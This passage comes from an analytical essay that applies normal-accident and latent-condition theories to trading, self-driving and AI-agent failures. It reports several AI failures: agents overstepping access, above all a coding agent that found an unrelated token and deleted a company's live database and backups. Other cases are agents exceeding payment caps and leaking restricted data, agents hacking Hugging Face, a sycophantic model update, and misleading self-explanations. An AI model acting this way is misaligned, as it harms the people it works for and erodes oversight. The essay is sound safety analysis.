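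Knight had set a limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. The positions reached about 6.65 billion dollars, more than 3,000 times the limit. They grew by about 2.5 million dollars a second on average, so an automatic stop could have halted the trading almost at once. Even without one, if the losses built up steadily, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have kept them to about 50 million dollars.

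Daniel Hawke, who headed the SEC unit responsible for the case, said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. The first question alone might not have revealed the danger, because components can interact dangerously without malfunctioning, as Leveson told an SEC meeting in remarks that Allspaw quotes. But anyone who asked what would limit the harm if the router sent far too many orders would see the need to cap its output.

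### Are these answers only hindsight?

The SEC wrote its order to show which rules Knight had broken, which limits its use as an explanation of the loss. It describes in detail what Knight lacked, but not why the technician believed he had updated every server, whether staff had received similar emails before with no trouble following, or why they chose the repair they tried. Allspaw argues that a list of things people failed to do cannot explain what they did. He also objects to the rule's requirement of "reasonably designed" controls, because almost any control will look unreasonable after a large enough loss.

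WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, gives his objection some support. It points out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, and that several of the findings, including the missing second technician and the failure to retest old code, resemble requirements in a separate regulation that the SEC proposed only in March 2013. A reviewer reading the 2010 rule before the loss might not have realized that it covered these lapses.

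The objection is much weaker for the controls on the router's output. When the SEC adopted the rule, it published an explanation, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which described a malfunctioning program that sent the same order repeatedly. At 1,000 orders a second, with an average of 300 shares at 20 dollars each, the program would send 120,000 orders worth 720 million dollars in two minutes. The SEC stated that controls applied before orders reached the market could prevent this. A commenter on Allspaw's article argued that the regulator had therefore prescribed the necessary controls years in advance. Allspaw answered that the rule left firms to decide what limits were "appropriate". That is true, but Knight had no automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure, so the choice of a threshold never arose.

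Other firms already used such controls. Clark and Ranjan (2012) interviewed nine firms that traded with their own money for *How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, published five months before Knight's loss. Six had experienced a runaway program of their own or been affected by another firm's. All nine had a "kill button" to stop trading, and most limited how many orders they could send in a given time.

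One of the incidents involved a fault like Knight's, in which the software had no record that it had already done its job. A program was not recording confirmations of its sell orders, so the firm's trading system kept sending more. A separate risk system detected the problem within seconds and shut down trading, and the outcome was very different from Knight's. This comparison is the best evidence for the latent-condition reading, although Clark and Ranjan do not name the firm or describe the incident in any detail.

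Some of their findings support Perrow instead. They found no clear pattern in what caused the runaway programs. At one firm, the fix for one runaway program introduced a bug that caused another. Most firms also applied fewer checks to some strategies because each check slowed trading. A reviewer could therefore have found weak safeguards at many firms without knowing which would suffer a large loss.

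The technician's slip was also an ordinary risk that the industry had recognized. In March 2012 the trade association FIA (2012) published recommendations for developing, testing and installing trading software. Other groups at Knight already had written procedures for this work, and one trading group had some strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses reached a set limit. Knight only had to extend these existing safeguards to the router.

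Perrow's theory better explains how the malfunction began and why the staff's repair made it worse. Reviewers probably would not have predicted that removing working code would spread the problem to seven more servers. Reason's theory better explains why a software fault cost 460 million dollars, because the weaknesses that let the loss grow had been present for at least a year and people outside the firm had publicly described the remedy. Perrow would probably not have counted the loss as a normal accident. He rejected that label for Fukushima and for the financial crisis of 2008, which, as Min and Borch note, he attributed to wrongdoing by financiers. By that standard, Knight had not tried hard enough to be safe, because it left its order router without the automatic limits its regulator required.

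## Are AI systems complex, tightly coupled and opaque in the sense the theories require?

Knight's programmers had written every rule that its router followed, so an engineer could read the code and find out why it had kept trading. Developers cannot do the same with a language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next and uses those predictions to answer questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. In most current agents, a language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out.

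Perrow rated whole systems rather than single machines, so his theory may apply differently to a model that only answers questions, an agent that can change live systems, and a group of agents that work together.

### Early attempts to place AI on Perrow's chart

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas made one of the first detailed attempts to apply Perrow's criteria to AI. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argued that many AI systems meet all of them, because nobody can fully see how the systems work and they act faster than people can intervene. He thought some might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants. He also pointed out that operators may not recognise a near accident in an opaque system, so they may get few useful warnings. He made an exception for slow decisions, such as when a court consults an algorithm before sentencing somebody, because people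 have time to spot a mistake.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns Perrow's theory into a procedure. An analyst lists everything an AI system controls, rates the coupling and complexity around each item, and reads the risk of a system accident from a table. The analyst then considers whether people could step in, which depends on how long the system's output takes to have an effect, how much of its state they can see, how closely they watch it, and how easily they can correct it.

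One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner, whose movements they rated as a medium risk and whose effect on the cleanliness of the floor they rated as a low one. They estimated that even a malicious person steering it could do only about $200 of damage. Before they published, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to help. They admitted in a footnote that this was more harm than they had thought possible. Their procedure requires an analyst to imagine how a system could do harm, which Perrow said people often cannot do.

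In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy placed existing AI systems near universities on Perrow's chart. They considered these systems complex but loosely coupled, because few connected one model to another. They expected later systems to become more tightly coupled and move towards nuclear plants on the chart. They also proposed adding two properties to Perrow's: availability, because almost anyone can obtain an AI model, and incompleteness, because models work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Availability increases the number of systems in use, and so the chance that at least one will have an accident, even though it doesn't make any one system more dangerous.

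All three works argued from the general features of AI and had no accident rates to compare. Bianchi and colleagues also wrote that AI systems could not take on tasks they weren't designed for. That is no longer true of AI agents, so the features need to be reassessed.

### Perrow's features one by one

Most of Perrow's eight features of complex systems are absent or weak in a model that only answers questions, but they become more common as developers add tools and other agents.

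| Feature of a complex system | Model answering questions | Agent with tools and live systems | Many agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts are close together | Hardly applies | Yes, if it shares files and accounts with other software | Yes, if the agents share them |
| One part serves several others | Little | Often, since one model plans, acts and checks | Often, since many agents may use one model |
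| Subsystems connect with one another | No | Yes | Yes |
| Substitutes are scarce | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Many feedback loops | Few | Yes, since each result affects the next action | Yes, also between agents |
| Controls affect one another | Partly, since a new instruction can have side effects | Yes | Yes |
| Operators rely on indirect signs | Partly, since they see the answer but not its cause | Yes, they rely on logs and the agent's own reports | Yes, and each agent sees only part of the work |
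| People understand the process only partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to whether it is complex in Perrow's sense. A parameter is a number adjusted during training. It can't jam or wear out, so two parameters can't fail and interact the way a valve and a warning light can. Bianchi and colleagues nevertheless cite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a sign of complexity.

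Kroll and colleagues warn against treating a large model as one simple component, because it combines what might otherwise be many components and human decisions. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of machine translation. Older systems worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each one. A single network now does the whole job, so engineers have no intermediate results to check for errors.

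Tight coupling varies more, because it depends mostly on what people let the system do.

| Feature of tight coupling | Model answering questions | Agent with tools and live systems | Many agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | No | Depends on the task: a software repair can usually wait, but a share trade may not | Depends on the task, and pausing one agent may not stop the others |
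| Steps have a fixed order | No | Seldom, since the agent chooses the order | Often, if the work passes from one agent to the next |
| Only one method reaches the goal | No | Seldom | Seldom |
| Little slack | No | Depends on its speed and permissions | Yes, if agents act at once on one another's output |
| Designers must provide buffers in advance | No, the reader can check the answer | Mostly, as approvals, limits and backups | Mostly |
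| Few substitutes | No | Depends on whether people can still do the work | Depends on this even more |

A model that only answers questions therefore belongs near universities on Perrow's chart. Its user can wait, ask another model or ignore the answer. If the user copies a wrong answer straight into a medical record, the tight coupling comes from the way the user works.

An agent's place on the chart depends on what it is used for. One that edits a copy of a program for somebody to review later is loosely coupled, while one that trades shares with a firm's money is in much the same position as Knight's router. Perrow's list is also awkward to apply to agents. He counted freedom over the order and method of work as a sign of loose coupling because people can use it to recover from a fault. With an agent, the program has most of that freedom, which may help it get round an obstacle but also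 makes its next step harder for the operator to predict. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly describes agents as combining the unpredictability of language models with the compounding effects of decisions made in real environments.

### Experiments with interacting agents

Groups of agents fit the idea of interactive complexity best, and researchers have begun to test them. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated five kinds of office work with ten language models. In one simulation, five agents with jobs such as support and billing dealt in turn with the same customer. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, but company policy also capped the customer's total. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and all ten models did so at least once. Under stronger pressure to perform, they paid more and checked earlier payments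 less often.

In another simulation, one agent passed questions about staff and other restricted matters to a specialist agent with wider access to company records. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached someone not entitled to it. The specialist could have asked what that person was allowed to see, but it never did.

The compensation result is closer to the accidents Leveson described, in which every part does what its designers specified, than to Perrow's system accidents. Perrow required two or more failures, but each agent had kept to its own limit. Anyone who knew both the individual limits and the overall cap could also have foreseen the problem, and Ma and colleagues had built the simulation to produce it. The simulation shows that agents can fail through their interactions even when each one seems to behave reasonably, but not that they fail in ways nobody could have anticipated.

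The same experiments suggest that coupling between agents can be fairly loose. When agents passed each other details of a discount, errors appeared in 96 runs, but a later step caught the error in 60 of them before it reached the customer. In a simulation of contract reviews, agents often failed to send the contract to the reviewer who had the relevant policy. Of the changes the researchers tried, removing time pressure gave the best combined improvement in choosing the reviewer and finding the flaw. Perrow would have expected this, since extra time is a form of slack.

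Some effects appear only in large groups of agents. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 agents played repeated coordination games. The groups developed shared conventions, and also biases that no single agent had, so testing each agent separately would have missed these biases.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes the term "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon" for the boundary at which individually reliable agents become unstable as a group, and offers a vocabulary and indicators for studying it. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) work through hypothetical scenarios. In one, herd behaviour among agents trading electricity on a smart grid makes the market volatile. The flash crash of 2010 makes this plausible, but a scenario cannot show how often it would happen.

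### Three kinds of opacity

People often call AI a "black box", but that phrase covers three different problems.

Opacity, in Perrow's theory, means that operators cannot follow the interactions within a system, and it misled the operators at Three Mile Island. Similarly, a manager who supervises several AI agents may see that each payment is within its limit but not notice the total.

Software has an advantage here because it can record every message and action. Ma and colleagues gave an AI auditor the records of 100 runs, 44 of which contained a known failure. The auditor found all 44, and 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that a reader could locate in the record. But the record helps only if somebody keeps it and reads it in time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that only 49 per cent of organizations can audit every action their agents take.

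Safeguards can hide a system's state, a problem Reason emphasized. Maas applies this idea to AI, warning that automatic monitors and fail-safes add parts that can fail unnoticed and make a fault harder to locate.

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, says it uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, to review some of the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews. The agent receives an explanation of the block and can often choose a safer route. Only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user. With fewer requests to approve, the user may pay more attention to those that remain, but may also never learn that the agent repeatedly tried something risky.

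An AI system's explanations can also hide its state. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that a system that reports a malfunction without explaining it is easier to repair than one that gives a misleading reason. They compare misleading explanations to those given by patients whose brain hemispheres could not share information. In experiments, these patients used the left hemisphere to confidently invent reasons for what the right one had done. An agent's plausible account of its own action is therefore weak evidence of the real reason for it.

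Neither Perrow nor Reason had in mind systems that learn behaviour their developers cannot fully explain. Engineers understood the physics of the reactor at Three Mile Island, and one more gauge could have shown the operators how much water was in the core. A developer can read every number inside a language model but still may not know why those numbers produce a particular answer, or what they will produce for a question nobody has tried. Barkett and colleagues consider today's AI systems less legible than any that earlier organizations had to manage.

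An accident that results from this third kind of opacity resembles a system accident less than it does an epistemic accident, which is caused by a well-founded belief that turns out to be false. Image-recognition programs, for example, did well on pictures they had never seen, including pictures from other collections, so engineers had good reason to think that the programs recognized objects roughly as people do. Then researchers found that changing a single pixel could make such a program misidentify a picture. According to work that Williams and Yampolskiy cite, the programs were relying on real, useful patterns that people cannot see and that are easy to disturb.

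The engineers had one false belief about what a program had learned, and their tests supported it. This was enough to cause the problem without a combination of failures. The problem also has the other features Downer attributes to epistemic accidents, such as being more likely in a new technology.

The comparison holds only while the belief is well founded. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, review experiments with language models and conclude that good behaviour under one form of oversight may not carry over to another with different tools, incentives or monitoring. If a developer knows this and still treats a passed test as proof of safety, the resulting accident isn't epistemic, because relying on the test has become a latent condition.

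### Is the coupling a design choice?

A reactor's leftover heat limits how far designers can loosen its coupling, but software seldom has such a physical limit. People can pause an agent, restore an earlier version of its files, or test a copy of the agent where it can do no harm. In 2018, Maas called AI more "flexible" than a nuclear plant and recommended reducing AI's coupling, speed or opacity where possible.

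Some of the changes are simple. Bianchi and colleagues imagine a language model connected to the controls of a self-driving car, and suggest a screen where the user confirms each operation. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend letting the model propose actions while a separate system authorizes them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a non-AI backup wherever people cannot easily correct the system or take it offline.

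Developers can also redesign the connections between agents. Ma and colleagues changed each of their five simulations, for example by making the specialist agent respect the permissions of whoever had asked the question. In 100 new runs, the targeted failure occurred only three times. This is good evidence that people can remove a known interaction, though each retest used only one model. However, their auditor also reported 30 other problems in the new runs, which the researchers classified as 14 related interaction risks, 14 operational failures and two unproven leads.

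The case for loose coupling depends heavily on being able to undo an agent's actions. Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls (requests by a model to use a tool) and judged that only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, were irreversible. If each action had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, an agent taking 100 actions would have about a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one that is irreversible. Real agents will not follow this arithmetic closely, because many tasks involve no irreversible actions and others involve several. Still, over a long task, an agent that nearly always takes reversible actions may take one that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer.

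To pause or restore a system effectively, people also have to notice the problem and understand it. Knight's staff restored an earlier version of their software and made the loss worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes detection, distributed systems and human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. Williams and Yampolskiy write that people who rely on automation become less able to take over from it. If a company's staff forget how to do a job, they can no longer substitute for the agent that does it, even if the software hasn't changed.

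How tightly an AI system is coupled therefore depends partly on its owners' design choices, and owners have reasons to couple it too tightly. Every approval, delay and spare employee adds expense or time, and Perrow had already seen commercial pressure tighten the coupling of ships.

### How far do agents act without human review?

*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. Their use of agents had risen sharply over the previous year, but in the spring of 2026 most organizations still limited what agents could do on their own.

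Surveys from the autumn suggest that letting AI act without review had become common, although their questions differed. Zorz reports that 70 per cent of organizations let agents act without a person's approval. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. These figures count organizations that allow some independent action, perhaps only in minor tasks, so they don't show what share of actions goes unreviewed.

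One survey found more caution among companies that use autonomous agents. In August, 56 per cent already let automated checks alone approve certain changes to live systems or were preparing to within a year, down from 75 per cent in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Companies rarely change their practice that much in a month, so some of the fall may reflect changed plans or different respondents. But the fall still suggests that companies can decide to loosen the coupling again.

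Anthropic's data come from actual use, though from late 2025 and early 2026. Using its own model, Claude, Anthropic judged that 73 per cent of tool calls had a person involved in some way and that 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard. Anthropic could not see any reviews that customers carried out later.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the periods from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were still watching, and had changed from approving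 each action to intervening when something went wrong.

That way of supervising an agent is reasonable if the user can see a mistake in time and reverse it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. Anthropic also found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people review agents least on complex tasks, where mistakes are hardest to trace.

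## Which theory explains documented AI failures?

The features of AI systems suggest what kinds of accident they might have, but learning what kinds they have had requires classifying real cases. Either theory, if read loosely, fits nearly all of those cases. For example, Knight Capital's loss could be classified as a system accident because of how it began, or as the product of latent conditions because of how it grew.

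### A procedure for classifying accidents

Two readers are more likely to reach the same verdict if they first agree on what belongs to the system. One workable rule is to include everything that the organization in charge could have changed, including its staff, its procedures and the way it used other companies' products. The readers then answer four questions:

1. **Did two or more failures interact?** A failure is anything that did not do what people needed it to do, even if it met its specification. Failures interact when one changes the effect of another.
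2. **Could the designers have anticipated the interaction?** The answer is yes if somebody had described it beforehand, or if asking what happens when each part fails would have revealed it.
3. **Was there time to step in?** The answer is yes if people could have prevented most of the harm after the first visible sign, using something they already had, such as a brake or an earlier version of the software.
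4. **Was a contributing weakness known, or could an ordinary check have found it?** A weakness counts only if correcting it would have prevented the accident or made it much smaller. A check is ordinary if the organization or others in its industry already used or recommended it.

The limit on ordinary checks is there because somebody can always think of a test afterwards that would have caught the fault.

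| Class | Answers |
|---|---|
| Component failure | One failure, or an interaction designers could have anticipated; no known or findable weakness; engineers already understood how such parts fail |
| Latent-condition | One failure, or an interaction designers could have anticipated; a known or findable weakness |
| System accident | An interaction designers could not have anticipated; too little time to step in; no known or findable weakness |
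| Epistemic accident | One failure, or an interaction designers could have anticipated; no known or findable weakness; the cause was a well-founded belief that proved false |
| Mixed | An interaction designers could not have anticipated, with a known or findable weakness, enough time to step in, or both |

Knight's loss counts as mixed under this procedure. So does an unexpected interaction that people had time to stop, because the system in that case was complex but not tightly coupled.

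### Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

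| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.5 | The software classifies her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
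| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that the woman was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms, and the car traveled about 60 feet during it. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

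Uber had weakened two other safeguards. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. The automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The operator that night had a television show streaming on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down.

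These failures interacted, since the software's slow recognition left the operator as the only safeguard and she wasn't watching. But designers could have anticipated this by asking what would happen if the operator looked away. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. People at Uber also knew about the weaknesses. The company trained its operators with dummies that crossed outside crosswalks, and operators said they routinely met pedestrians doing the same on the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, although they seldom checked the videos.

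The crash was therefore a latent-condition accident. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, but its evidence shows that Uber had relied on her attention and done little to ensure it. These weaknesses were a good reason to change the system, but Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and nobody could have predicted from the weaknesses when a crash would happen.

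### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

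During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

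The GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

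The accident partly fits each theory. Nobody seems to have predicted that these changes would combine in this way, but the missing test was a weakness OpenAI could have found by comparing its tests with the risks it was already discussing. A reader might object that anyone could have guessed that training a model on approval would encourage flattery. If so, the interaction was foreseeable, and this was a latent-condition accident.

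### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The faults overlapped but had separate causes, and each belongs in a different class.

On 5 August a routing error began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread requests among its servers raised that share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. This was a latent-condition accident, because ordinary monitoring of traffic could have revealed the original error, and an engineer could have anticipated the later problem by asking whether the change might send requests to the wrong servers.

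On 25 August a wrong setting on some servers caused Claude to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A single fault directly caused the harm, so this was a component failure. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, but it does not mention an earlier one.

The remaining bug's history went back further, to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips. That bug sometimes made the software choose completely wrong words, and its behaviour could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

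The compiler bug is a mixed case for Perrow's theory. It comes close to his idea of interactive complexity, because removing one fault exposed another that nobody knew about and was hard to understand even afterwards. It also resembles an epistemic accident, since the engineers had evidence for their belief that the workaround was no longer needed. But the coupling was loose, because engineers could restore the earlier code, and they did so for one model about ten days later.

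Anthropic was slow to find all three bugs. Its tests missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also overlapped, which led to contradictory complaints. An analyst who treated the episode as one accident would call it mixed, because the overlap was an unexpected interaction that delayed the repairs.

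### AI agents that deleted data in 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that this took a single command to Railway, which hosted the data.

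The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details did not work. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, which it found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete live data. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records a 30-hour outage. Railway later restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

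Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds, but the accident did not depend on a strange interaction. Limiting what each token can do and keeping a recent backup somewhere else are ordinary security measures. The website Botcrawl notes that, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In reply to a forum question from the customer sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway said it had used grace periods for deletions before the accident and had now added a two-day one. The earlier grace periods apparently had not covered the command the agent used.

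This was a latent-condition accident. The most unusual part of the accident was the agent's search for a token, but a thief or a careless employee could have done the same damage with that token.

Similar accidents followed. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code allegedly destroyed a developer's work in September. In October, an agent with access to a television producer's live server reportedly wiped a finished season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. On the published facts, the television case is also a latent-condition accident, because limiting the agent's access would have protected the season. The deletion of the 48,000 files probably is one too, though less is known about what the developer had allowed the agent to do. These accidents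 fit Reason's idea that one general failing, here giving agents more access than they need, produces many different accidents.

The answers for the best-documented cases are:

| Case | Interaction designers could not have anticipated? | Time to step in? | Known or findable weakness? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | No | Yes | Yes | Latent-condition |
| GPT-4o update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
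| Anthropic's routing error | No | Yes | Yes | Latent-condition |
| Anthropic's stray characters | No, one failure | Yes | No | Component failure |
| Anthropic's compiler bug | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed |
| PocketOS deletion | No | No | Yes | Latent-condition |

None of these was a system accident. The two with unexpected interactions left people days to respond, and the one that left no time was easy to understand. Perrow's theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so these cases support Reason's theory but don't test Perrow's under the conditions where it is strongest.

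### Accidents that begin in software development

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the standard theories miss an important cause of military software accidents. Normal accident theory and research on high-reliability organizations both focus on what happens once the armed forces are using a system, but designers make most of the decisions that affect safety much earlier. American military software usually follows a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and users try it only near the end, when changes are expensive.

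In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its crew had reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. The display gave the altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had argued in the 1970s for displaying the rate of change and lost. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls had confused the crew about who was steering. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

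These cases are more of a problem for Perrow's theory than for Reason's, which Ding leaves out of the comparison. Reason counted designers among the people who create latent conditions, and the McCain collision is a latent-condition accident by the four questions. Ding adds an explanation for such conditions: programmers hear too little from the people who will use their software.

One of Ding's cases comes close to a system accident. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In one of these shootdowns, radars that were close together and tracking the same aircraft had produced false missile tracks, which Ding considers relatively unpredictable. But the batteries' more general trouble telling friend from foe had already shown up in training exercises.

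Ding's evidence for the effect of the waterfall process comes from only three sets of accidents and one success, the software that planned the Kabul airlift of 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. But if most military software is developed with the waterfall process, most accidents will involve such software whether or not the process makes accidents more likely. A better test would compare accident rates for similar systems developed in different ways.

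Early feedback from users is a limited remedy because it helps mainly with faults they can recognize. A sailor can tell that a control is awkward, but a person who enjoys a model's flattery may not notice the harm. OpenAI consulted users before releasing the GPT-4o update, and their approval helped persuade it to go ahead.

### Biases in the record

The public record probably makes latent conditions look more common than they are, because companies find it easier to publish accidents they can explain. Suppose AI companies have 80 serious latent-condition accidents and 20 serious system accidents. If they explain and publish half of the first kind but only a tenth of the second, the record will contain 40 latent-condition accidents and two system accidents. System accidents will make up about 5 per cent of the published failures, although they are 20 per cent of all the failures.

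Even published cases can lack the necessary evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI incident databases are voluntary and usually omit sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, that would help identify causes. Companies can also decide how much outsiders examine. OpenAI limited METR and another research group to one week of events when it asked them to review its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Researchers then tend to choose the best-documented cases. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did this, and that their cases show how organizations drift towards failure but not how often they fail.

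An inquiry's purpose affects what it finds. The NTSB must by law recommend improvements, so it has good reason to look for correctable weaknesses. That makes its reports useful for preventing accidents but also favours Reason's theory. Military inquiries have a different bias. Ding says the operators who usually staff them avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

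Evidence gathered before an accident is the best protection against hindsight, because the outcome could not have influenced how it was gathered. Government auditors published criticisms of the Navy's Aegis testing three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, but they had finished their interviews months before the shootdown. Uber's records of operators using their phones are valuable for the same reason.

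As Silvast and Kelman pointed out, the verdict can depend on where people draw the system's boundary. Companies therefore also have an interest in that choice. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage after engineers reportedly let its coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used, according to Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026). Amazon called this user error, as OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) records. That description treats the agent as the system and the engineers as outsiders who misused it. If the system includes the engineers and the permissions they gave Kiro, the outage looks like a latent-condition accident.

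Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that lasted six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that AI-written code had not caused it. Without a full post-mortem, nobody outside the company can answer the four questions for these outages.

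Williams and Yampolskiy recommend repeating an analysis with different boundaries. The verdict on PocketOS stays the same whether the system is PocketOS or Railway, because each had a weakness that an ordinary check could have found. But the verdict on GPT-4o changes if the system is only the training process, because that boundary excludes the missing test and the decision to release the update, leaving only an interaction that nobody anticipated.

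## When does adding a safeguard make a system safer?

Several of the companies in these cases, including Railway and Anthropic, responded by adding a safeguard. Perrow argued that a safeguard can also do harm, because it adds a new part to the system and people may behave differently once they have it.

### Perrow's case against more safeguards

In 1981 Perrow wrote that safety systems, backup systems and good training all help prevent accidents. He also complained that American regulators had let older nuclear plants run without a backup shutdown system because it would have cost too much to install. But he argued that the complexity of such systems "outruns all controls", including the controls that people add to manage it.

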